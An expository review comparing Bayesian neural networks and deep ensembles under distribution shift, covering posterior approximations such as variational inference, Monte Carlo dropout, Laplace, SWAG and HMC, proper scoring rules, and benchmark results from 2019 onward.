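# Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles under distribution shift: what the experiments since 2019 show

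## What is compared, and how it is scored

A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability for each possible label. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples. Modern networks have millions of weights. Ordinary training produces a single setting of them, called a point estimate, which the network uses for every later prediction.

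Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles both average predictions over several settings of a network's weights instead of relying on one. A Bayesian neural network averages over a probability distribution on its weights. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks, usually five or ten, trained separately from different random starts. Both methods are meant to give probabilities that better match how often the predictions are correct. A single network can be accurate and still be far more confident than its accuracy justifies, and the problem usually grows under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues knew of no earlier large comparison of such methods under shift when they ran theirs, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019).

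### The posterior and the average over it

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\mathcal D$ for the training data, $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The researcher first chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, most often a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights in the light of the data:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{\int p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\,d\theta}$$

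The product is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training set. Ordinary training already searches for the peak of this distribution. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues set out in *Laplace Redux* (2021), minimising the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large weights amounts to finding the $\theta$ with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior. But Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, insist that this is not yet Bayesian inference, because the prediction still rests on one setting. A Bayesian prediction rests on all of them, each weighted by its posterior density:

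$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta$$

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, give the usual reason for expecting the Bayesian model average to help under shift. Many settings of the weights explain the training data about equally well, but their predictions should differ on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the average less confident. This may not happen, because two settings that fit the training photographs can also make the same mistake on a blurred one.

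Nobody can compute either integral exactly for a network of useful size. For any single $\theta$ the numerator of Bayes' rule is easy, and *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) puts the difficulty in the denominator, which runs over every possible setting. With a million weights, a grid of only ten values per weight would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, add that the functional form of a network does not lend itself to exact integration. The posterior also has many separate peaks, as *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) stresses, so a good summary of one region may miss the rest. In practice researchers draw $S$ settings from some approximation to the posterior (or from a tempered version of it, made sharper or flatter on purpose) and average what they predict:

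$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s)$$

### Where the sampled weights come from

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. That divergence contains the unknown denominator, here $p(\mathcal D)$, but writing it out isolates the unknown part:

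$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]+\log p(\mathcal D)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so we only need to minimise the other two. One keeps $q$ near the prior and the other rewards fit to the data. Mean-field variational inference takes $q$ to be an independent Gaussian for each weight. Blundell and colleagues learn a mean and a standard deviation per weight by ordinary gradient descent. At every step they draw random noise, scale it by the standard deviations, add the means, and compute gradients through the resulting network. Independence is a strong assumption, since such a $q$ cannot represent correlations between weights.

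Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to limit overfitting, and engineers normally disable it for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They ran each input through the network several times, with different units missing each time, and averaged the outputs. They also derived a variational interpretation in which $q$ is a distribution over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns and the target is the posterior of a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object to this interpretation because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers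 often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

The Laplace approximation starts where training stops. Around the trained weights $\hat\theta$ the loss looks like a bowl, so a second-order expansion has no slope term, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\,H^{-1}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\theta$. The Laplace approximation gives the weights less spread in directions where the loss rises more steeply. For ten million weights the full matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries, so practitioners keep only parts of it, or apply the method to only the last layer and leave the other layers at their trained values. Daxberger and colleagues make the last-layer version the default in their software. The newer package *laplax* (2025) also offers the Laplace approximation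 as an efficient addition after training.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also puts a Gaussian around one solution, but gets its shape from the path of training. Maddox and colleagues start from a trained solution and continue running stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which updates the weights after each small batch of data. They use a high constant learning rate so that the weights keep moving around the region instead of settling. They then fit a Gaussian to the weights visited, with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance, and sample new weights from it.

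Two further methods sample without assuming any Gaussian. Both use the energy $U(\theta)=-\log p(\theta)-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$, which is low where the posterior is high. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to each training step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\hat U(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\epsilon_k$$

The step size is $\eta$, the noise $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw, and the hat on $U$ marks an estimate from a small batch. Without the noise term, this is plain gradient descent. The noise keeps the weights moving around the posterior instead of settling at the lowest energy, and after a warm-up period the researcher keeps the visited settings as samples. Welling and Teh showed in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that these converge to true posterior samples as the step size shrinks. Real runs use finite steps,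 which Maddox and colleagues identify as a source of error.

*Sampling Constrained Continuous Probability Distributions* (2022) explains Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with a frictionless puck that slides over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the current setting of the weights, and the height is the energy $U$. The algorithm gives the puck a random push, simulates its path, and takes the end point as a proposal. It accepts or rejects the proposal using a ratio of posterior densities, in which the unknown denominator cancels. Proposals land far from where they started and still have a high chance of acceptance, and a long enough run yields samples from the exact posterior. However, every simulated step needs gradients over the whole training set. The experiments in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* ran in parallel on hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised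 chips. HMC is therefore more a reference for judging methods that need less compute than a candidate for practical use.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble as an alternative to all this. Their procedure for classification is short:

1. Draw $M$ random initial settings of the weights. They recommend $M=5$.
2. Train each network on the entire training set, independently of the others and with the examples in a different random order.
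3. For a new input, run all $M$ networks and average their probabilities with equal weight: $p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m)$.

They also offered extra training on slightly perturbed inputs as an optional step. They advised against bagging, the older practice of training each member on its own random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments this loss of data hurt performance. Random starting weights and random data order made the members varied enough.

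Step 3 uses the Monte Carlo formula for the Bayesian model average, with $M$ in place of $S$. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles therefore compute predictions the same way but obtain their network weights differently.

### One mode or several

A mode is a region of weight space around one good solution. Networks have many modes, and separate training runs generally end in different ones. Mean-field variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG are single-mode approximations because each describes the region around one solution. A deep ensemble is the simplest multi-mode approximation, with one point in each of several modes and no information about their shape. MultiSWAG covers several modes and also describes their shape, by fitting a SWAG Gaussian around each of several separately trained solutions. Seligmann and colleagues do the same with other methods, under the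 collective name MultiX.

| Method | What it averages over | Modes | Cost beyond training one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | an independent Gaussian for each weight | one | twice the parameters; one forward pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one trained network with random units missing | one | one forward pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | a Gaussian over the last layer only | one | one pass over the training data |
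| SWAG | a Gaussian fitted to late training weights | one | further training; stored copies of the weights; one forward pass per sample |
| SGLD | settings visited along one noisy path | usually one | further training; stored copies; one forward pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ separately trained settings | several | $M$ training runs; $M$ forward passes |
| MultiSWAG | $M$ SWAG Gaussians | several | $M$ SWAG runs; one forward pass per sample |
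| HMC | the exact posterior, in the limit | all, in the limit | gradients over all the data at every step |

The rows for dropout and SGLD are debatable. Gal and Ghahramani call their dropout distribution highly multi-modal, since each unit is either present or absent. But the resulting networks are all variants of one trained network, so Seligmann and colleagues treat dropout as an approximation of a single mode. SGLD could in principle move between modes, but *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) starts it from a trained solution and groups it with the methods that follow a single trajectory.

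### Which inputs go in

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for at least three different tests, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common test uses artificial corruption. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C is its test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five strengths. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds of corruption, which makes 80 shifted versions of the test set. A blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so the correct labels are known. The inputs change but the relation of label to input stays the same, which is the definition of covariate shift. Experimenters can also control how severe the shift is, because the corruption increases in known steps.

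Shifts that occur in practice can't be set to a chosen severity. WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications, includes laboratory images of cells from different experimental batches and photographs from wildlife cameras. Sørensen and colleagues trained networks to identify sleep stages from electrical recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. Predictions can be scored as before, since every recording is still labelled with a stage of wakefulness or sleep. But the cohorts can differ in the animals, the recording equipment and the conventions of the people who label the stages, all at once. When those conventions differ, the relation between input and label changes too. Such data may therefore not meet the definition of covariate shift, and results on CIFAR-10-C may not carry over to them.

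The remaining test uses inputs that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. For example, an experimenter trains a network on CIFAR-10 and tests it on photographs of house numbers. None of the ten labels fits, so the experimenter can't measure accuracy and checks only whether the network becomes less sure. A usual measure is the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The AUROC usually summarizes how well entropy separates foreign inputs from familiar ones. It is the probability that a random foreign input has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

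A method can be good at detecting shifted data and still predict poorly on it. Sørensen and colleagues also ran a detection test on whole recordings from the shifted groups, whose true labels do belong to the known classes. Spindle, an earlier sleep-scoring system, had the best AUROC in the study at 0.88, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for two ordinary single networks. Yet on the same shifted groups Spindle assigned worse probabilities to the true sleep stages, with an average log-likelihood of −0.68 against −0.48 and −0.42 for the single networks. A claim that a method is "robust out of distribution" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

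### The four scores

Take $N$ test inputs and $K$ classes, and let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on input $n$. The model's prediction $\hat y_n$ is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat y_n=y_n]$$

The log-likelihood depends only on the predicted probability of the true label. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. With the sign reversed, it is called the log loss.

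$$\mathrm{LL}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{n,y_n}$$

The Brier score is the squared error averaged over all $K$ classes, and lower is better. Dividing by $K$ follows Ovadia and colleagues. Without it, every score is $K$ times as large, so scores can be compared only if they use the same convention.

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_{nk}-\mathbf 1[k=y_n]\big)^2$$

Expected calibration error measures whether confidence matches the rate of success. Of a hundred predictions that a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Since few predictions have exactly the same confidence, the usual method sorts them into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$ and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each:

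$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

Seligmann and colleagues calculate expected calibration error with ten bins and also report a signed version, which omits the absolute value. The signed error is negative when a model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident, a difference that can't be seen in the standard version.

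Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The log-likelihood and the Brier score are both proper. For the log-likelihood, if an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is zero only when $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, which means $p=q$. Accuracy is not proper by this definition, because with two classes a correct forecast at 0.51 scores the same as one at 0.99.

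Expected calibration error is not proper either, and here the failure matters more. On a test set with ten equally frequent classes, a forecaster that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a calibration error of exactly zero, because its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right one time in ten. A classifier that is right 95% of the time at a constant confidence of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine classes, has a calibration error of 0.04, which is nominally worse. Log-likelihood ranks them correctly, at −2.30 for the forecaster and −0.35 for the classifier. Ovadia and colleagues point out more generally that a forecaster which always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The problem is worse under shift, because such a forecaster's calibration error stays at zero however heavily the images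 are corrupted, as long as the class frequencies hold.

The Brier score accounts for resolution as well as calibration. It equals the uncertainty about the labels, minus resolution, plus a calibration term. Resolution is how far individual forecasts usefully depart from the overall label frequencies. The forecaster that always predicts those frequencies has a calibration term and a resolution of zero, so its score equals the label uncertainty, 0.09.

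The proper scores have weaknesses too. If a model gives one true label a probability of one in a million, that adds 13.8 to the total log loss, so a few extreme mistakes can decide a comparison. The Brier score limits this effect, since a single input scores at most $2/K$ with $K$ classes, but it is insensitive to rare events. A low calibration error is useful only alongside good accuracy or a good proper score, so a paper that reports calibration alone has not shown that its model's probabilities are useful.

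### What averaging guarantees

Suppose three models give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Their log losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.82. The average of the three probabilities is 0.65, and its log loss is $-\log 0.65=0.43$, about half that mean.

This is no accident of the numbers. The logarithm is a concave function: its curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. That is Jensen's inequality, and with the sign reversed it reads

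$$-\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Big)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the true class. The two sides are equal only when all the models give it the same probability. Nothing in the argument depends on how anyone obtained the models, or on whether the input resembles the training data. It holds for five ensemble members, for thirty draws from a SWAG Gaussian and for samples from HMC, on clean images and on corrupted ones. It holds for a poor approximation to the posterior as much as for a good one. An improvement over the average member is therefore no evidence that a method has found the right posterior.

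The Brier score has the same guarantee, because squared error is convex. With two classes, the three models above have a mean Brier score of 0.27, and their averaged prediction scores 0.12. Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three models give the correct class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in a two-class problem, two of them are right, but the average is 0.40, so the combined prediction is wrong.

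The averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they disagree about the top class. This helps calibration if the members are overconfident, as networks under shift usually are, but hurts it if they are already calibrated or underconfident.

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged prediction does at least as well as the members do on average, but the best member may do better. In the example, either of the two good models alone would have had a far smaller loss than the averaged prediction. The inequality does not guarantee an improvement over ordinary training either. A deep ensemble can be expected to improve on a single network because its members are ordinarily trained networks, so their mean loss is about what a single network would achieve. The same improvement is not assured for draws from an approximate posterior.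 If the Gaussian is too wide, each draw may predict worse than the trained network at its centre, and the averaged prediction can be worse than that network's even though it improves on the draws' mean loss.

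## The case for deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are practical because their members are ordinary networks. An engineer who can train one network can train four more with the same code and average the five outputs. The engineer doesn't have to choose a prior, fit a family of distributions or set a dropout rate. Mean-field variational inference takes far more work. To run it on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues removed batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network during training), changed the activation functions, estimated the spread of the prior from the data and ran an automated search for good starting values.

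Defenders of deep ensembles hold that they match or beat approximate Bayesian methods on images, text and tabular data, and that their lead usually grows as the shift gets more severe. This view is still common in 2026. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists weaker performance than ensembles under shift among the disadvantages of variational Bayesian networks. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on separating real objects from artefacts in astronomical images, gives the usual reasons for choosing an ensemble, which are that it leaves the architecture unchanged and that its uncertainty estimates are often good in practice.

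### The 2019 benchmark

Much of the support comes from one study, the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. They compared seven methods:

- a single network;
- the same network with temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data;
- a deep ensemble of ten members;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- mean-field variational inference, which they call stochastic variational inference;
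- dropout and variational inference applied to the last layer only (two methods).

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (2019) tuned every method with an automated search, except on ImageNet, and kept the settings with the best log-likelihood on held-out data from the training distribution. It did not tune any method on shifted inputs. The sampling methods also had plenty of samples. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dropout averaged 128 forward passes per image, compared with ten for the ensemble.

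| Data | Network | Shifted or foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | small convolutional network | rotated and shifted digits; letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at five strengths; house numbers |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 50-layer residual network | the same 80 combinations |
| 20 Newsgroups, forum posts on ten topics | LSTM, a recurrent network for text | posts on ten other topics; unrelated sentences |
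| Criteo, 37 million online adverts, clicked or not | network with three hidden layers | categorical values replaced at random |
| Genomics, DNA from ten classes of bacteria | convolutional network | DNA from 60 other classes |

The appendix gives quartiles of each score over all the corrupted versions of a dataset. These are the medians, with lower values better throughout:

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 calibration error | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet calibration error | Criteo Brier | Criteo calibration error |
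|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | none | none | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
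| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |

These Brier scores are evidently not divided by the number of classes, so a forecaster that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 0.1 scores 0.9 here, not 0.09.

The ensemble had the best median Brier score and log loss on all three datasets. Its median log loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.65, against 0.77 for dropout and 1.12 for the single network. On ImageNet it was 2.45, against 2.91 for the single network and 3.05 for dropout. Dropout did worse than the single network on ImageNet by both scores, although Ovadia and colleagues describe ensembles and dropout as better than every other method across corruptions. Dropout did improve calibration on ImageNet, which is probably why it looked good there. The last-layer methods helped little or not at all on either image dataset.

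The text and genomics experiments mixed familiar inputs with foreign ones and measured accuracy on the predictions above a confidence threshold. A model does well on this test if it has low confidence on inputs that fit none of its classes. Ensembles did best on both datasets. On the newsgroup posts, they were the only method with consistently higher entropy on the ten unfamiliar topics. The bacterial data were harder for every method, and even the best had fewer than 65% correct among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9.

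### Where ensembles did not win

On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unshifted digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, on heavily rotated or displaced ones. It was less confident in general, and its confident predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods. Ovadia and colleagues treat MNIST as unrepresentative because the methods ranked differently on their other datasets.

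A defender of Bayesian methods could argue that variational inference won on MNIST because that was the only image dataset on which it covered every layer. In the CIFAR-10 network it covered just one layer in each residual branch (the repeated block from which such networks are built), and on ImageNet there was no full version. But MNIST is also the easiest of the datasets and its network the smallest, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the method won because it was fully implemented or because the problem was easier and the network smaller.

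The CIFAR-10 results show a weaker form of the same pattern. At the mild end of the corruption range, variational inference was slightly worse than the single network, with a lower-quartile Brier score of 0.250 against 0.243. At the severe end, it was second to the ensemble, with an upper-quartile score of 0.604 against 0.572. Dropout scored 0.633 and the single network 0.747.

Variational inference was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet and with LSTMs, and on Criteo training failed outright. Its Brier score on Criteo was 0.512 and its calibration error 0.254 at all three quartiles. About a quarter of the adverts in the data received a click, so these are almost exactly the scores of a model that predicts "no click" with near certainty every time. This failure counts heavily against the method as a tool for engineers, but it is poor evidence about Bayesian averaging,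 because a network that ignores its input has no useful posterior to average over.

Criteo was also the dataset on which dropout overtook the ensemble, with a slightly better Brier score once the experimenters had randomised more than about 60% of the categorical values. The upper quartiles were 0.393 for dropout and 0.395 for the ensemble. The ensemble's median calibration error was no better than the single network's, and dropout's was lower than both. As the shift grew, the ensemble's forecasts also lost resolution, the ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones, faster than any other method's.

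Even on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was better calibrated than dropout only under strong corruption. Dropout had lower calibration error at the lower quartile and, by 0.003, at the median. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's error was 0.110 and dropout's was 0.174. The case for ensembles under mild corruption on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the Brier score and log loss, which also reflect accuracy.

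### Five members, and one wider network

Most users need fewer than ten members. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under increasing blur, with up to 50 members on CIFAR-10. Scores kept improving with size, but five members, the number Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had recommended, gave most of the gain.

One objection is that ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so capacity alone might explain the result. A test of this doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each convolutional layer) in the CIFAR-10 single network and in the dropout network. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, so the wider network still had far fewer than the ensemble. The test rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it didn't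 compare the ensemble with a single network of equal size.

### From computer graphics to real streets

Lakshminarayanan, the first author of the original deep-ensemble proposal, was also an author of the 2019 benchmark, so a comparison by other researchers is useful. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout. They trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. Earlier comparisons had fixed the number of ensemble members and dropout forward passes, so the researchers repeated theirs with several different numbers, up to 32 for one task and 16 for the other.

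Their first task was depth completion: given a camera image and a laser scan that covers about 4% of the pixels, estimate the distance at every pixel. The training set had 18,930 synthetic examples and the test set 1,000 real ones from KITTI, a collection recorded from a moving car. For each pixel the network output a Gaussian over possible distances. The authors scored these forecasts in two ways:

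1. They ranked pixels by predicted uncertainty and compared the ranking with one by actual error. A good ranking lets a user discard the worst estimates.
2. They built intervals meant to contain the true distance with a given probability, and counted how often they did. This extends calibration error from classes to continuous quantities.

Ensembles ranked the pixels better than dropout at every size, though both methods improved at a similar rate. Calibration also improved as the ensemble grew, but dropout's calibration got steadily worse with more forward passes. Dropout therefore could not have caught up in this experiment by using more computation at prediction time.

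The second task was to assign every pixel of a street image to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or pavement. Gustafsson and colleagues trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on 500 real photographs from Cityscapes. Adding a few members to the ensemble cut its calibration error drastically before the improvement levelled off, and its predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly too cautious. Dropout also improved, but levelled off while still overconfident. The team trained 26 networks for the ensembles and eight for dropout, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

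They also checked how close the methods come to a proper posterior by measuring the KL divergence between each method's predictions and HMC's on two toy problems, with networks small enough for HMC. Ensembles were closer to HMC than dropout, SGLD or a related sampler with momentum. When they replaced Adam, their default optimiser, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the two samplers were closer than ensembles on the regression problem. But the samplers had run 256 times as long as a single ensemble member. When they added momentum to gradient descent and cut that factor to 64, ensembles were closer again.

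Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the ensembles' advantage over dropout to random starting weights, which let the members settle in different modes. This explanation fits their street-labelling experiment only loosely, because the main part of every network started from the same ImageNet-trained weights and only the remaining layers started from random ones. They also concede that carefully tuning dropout might close the gap on a particular task. An engineer would have many combinations to consider, since both the dropout rate and the layers it applies to must be chosen.

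*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) tested how the placement of dropout affects a network that estimates depth from one image. It compared dropout throughout the encoder (the half that compresses the image) or the decoder (the half that reconstructs a depth map) with dropout in only their first or last layers. The results varied greatly with the placement, but ensembles had better uncertainty scores than every dropout variant.

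### Later benchmarks

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) collects 83 tested implementations, covering 19 methods and nine tasks. Google Research's accompanying announcement, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, presents the collection as a successor to several benchmarks, including the one from 2019, and stresses how extensively its contributors tuned each method. The paper does not rank the methods, though. Its main figure plots accuracy and calibration error for eight methods on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it, but the authors deliberately left out the legend to discourage readers from picking winners. They refer readers who want a comparison to online leaderboards.

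*Uncertainty Baselines* includes variational inference among its ImageNet methods, so a working implementation existed two years after the first benchmark, whose own attempt on that dataset had failed. Nado and colleagues also observe that later re-examinations often find a simple baseline works best, because the original experiments were flawed or poorly tuned. That observation could support the case for ensembles, which are a simple baseline, but the 2019 variational networks may also have been poorly tuned.

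Ensembles still come first in more recent image studies. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three vision transformers, a newer architecture than the residual network. They pre-trained each one separately on 13 million images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. On ordinary test images, accuracy rose from 80.7% for one network to 82.2% for the ensemble, and log loss fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.03 because the single network was already well calibrated, but temperature scaling brought the ensemble back to 0.01 without affecting its log loss. The ensemble was also slightly better at recognising foreign images, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.91 on the easier sets and 0.79 against 0.78 on the harder ones.

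In their other image experiment, Lafage and colleagues had networks label the pixels of synthetic driving scenes, and they did include a Bayesian method, Monte Carlo dropout. A four-member ensemble scored 74.9% on mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The single network scored 71.6% and dropout 68.8%. Calibration was again the ensemble's weak point, with an error of 1.58%, compared with 1.52% for dropout and 0.51% for the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the altered images used in training. Across their results, ensembles lead on accuracy and log loss but can't be assumed to be better calibrated when the inputs are familiar.

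Unlike those two experiments, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) used corrupted photographs, at the highest strength in CIFAR-10-C. It compared a single 18-layer residual network, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble (a less resource-intensive scheme in which members share most of their weights), each over five random seeds. The deep ensemble was the most accurate and the best calibrated, but its scores were still poor. It had 57.5% accuracy, a log loss of 1.68 and a calibration error of 0.21, which means its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

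Deep ensembles can lose their lead outside image classification. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) covers seven engineering datasets with numeric targets. Its main score is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. On unshifted data, a Bayesian neural network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble all averaged about 0.96 coverage, and a statistical test found no reliable difference in interval quality between methods. Under the most severe shift, coverage collapsed, and no method kept it at the intended level unless it could decline to make a prediction.

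### What the comparisons left out

The ranking has held up best against Monte Carlo dropout, the easiest Bayesian method to run and the one most of these studies chose. The image experiments of 2025 and 2026 include no variational inference, Laplace approximation or SWAG. Ovadia and colleagues picked popular methods that could handle large datasets, and did not test the Laplace approximation, SWAG or samplers such as SGLD. Every averaging method they ran except the ensemble stayed around a single solution, and two treated only the last layer as uncertain. Beating these methods is easier than beating the best posterior approximation anyone could have built, even in 2019.

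Most of the shifts were also artificial. Software produced the blurred photographs, rotated digits and scrambled advert records, and Ovadia and colleagues say the scrambling only coarsely imitates how categories come and go in real advertising data. Their text and genomics tests used real data, but only as out-of-distribution inputs with no correct label. Gustafsson and colleagues did test on real labelled photographs after training on computer graphics, a shift they chose for its difficulty.

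## The case for richer Bayesian approximations

The Bayesian methods that performed worse than the ensemble in the 2019 benchmark each stayed near a single solution. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this is why they did worse. In their view, a deep ensemble comes closer to the Bayesian model average than the single-mode methods usually called Bayesian, so its success is a reason to look for better approximations. (Whether the ensemble is itself Bayesian is a separate dispute.) Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, an ensemble of SWAG Gaussians, as the next step.

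### The argument

Averaging over the posterior is worthwhile only if the posterior is broad. If the training data left just one plausible setting of the weights, the average would hardly differ from that network's prediction. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the data leave many plausible settings for a modern network, and that overconfidence arises because ordinary training picks one of them and ignores how much their predictions differ.

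They then ask which settings are worth averaging. Two settings can both fit the data and still compute nearly the same function, so the second adds almost nothing to the average. Someone who can run only ten networks should therefore want ten that make different predictions, even if they are not faithful samples from the posterior. This departs from the usual aim of approximate inference, which is to match the posterior as closely as possible.

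The third premise is that predictions change little within a mode and a lot between modes. If so, samples from a mean-field Gaussian are mostly near-duplicates, while separately trained networks are not. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with a toy regression problem of 120 points and a network with three hidden layers of ten units, small enough for HMC to closely approximate the true average. As they added networks to a deep ensemble, up to 50, its predictions quickly approached those from HMC. The predictions from mean-field variational inference stayed about equally far from HMC's however many samples they drew, and were extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

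The last premise is that a single network is a poor summary of a mode. Good solutions tend to lie in broad valleys of low loss, and networks from different parts of a valley can fit the training data equally well but differ on test data. Broad valleys also take up much more of the weight space than narrow ones, so they should dominate the Bayesian average. An ordinary ensemble has one network in each valley and counts them equally, however broad each valley is. Sampling several networks from each valley should therefore improve the average.

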